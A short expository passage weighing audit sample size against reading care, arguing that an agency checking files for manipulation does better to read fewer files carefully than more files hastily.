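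An agency with too few readers may have them read faster to maintain the number of files it checks. In the example, reading 100 files and noticing a quarter of the manipulated ones gives the same 22% chance of finding any as reading 50 and noticing half. The faster readers would also pass more manipulated files as clean, so reading a smaller sample carefully is better.
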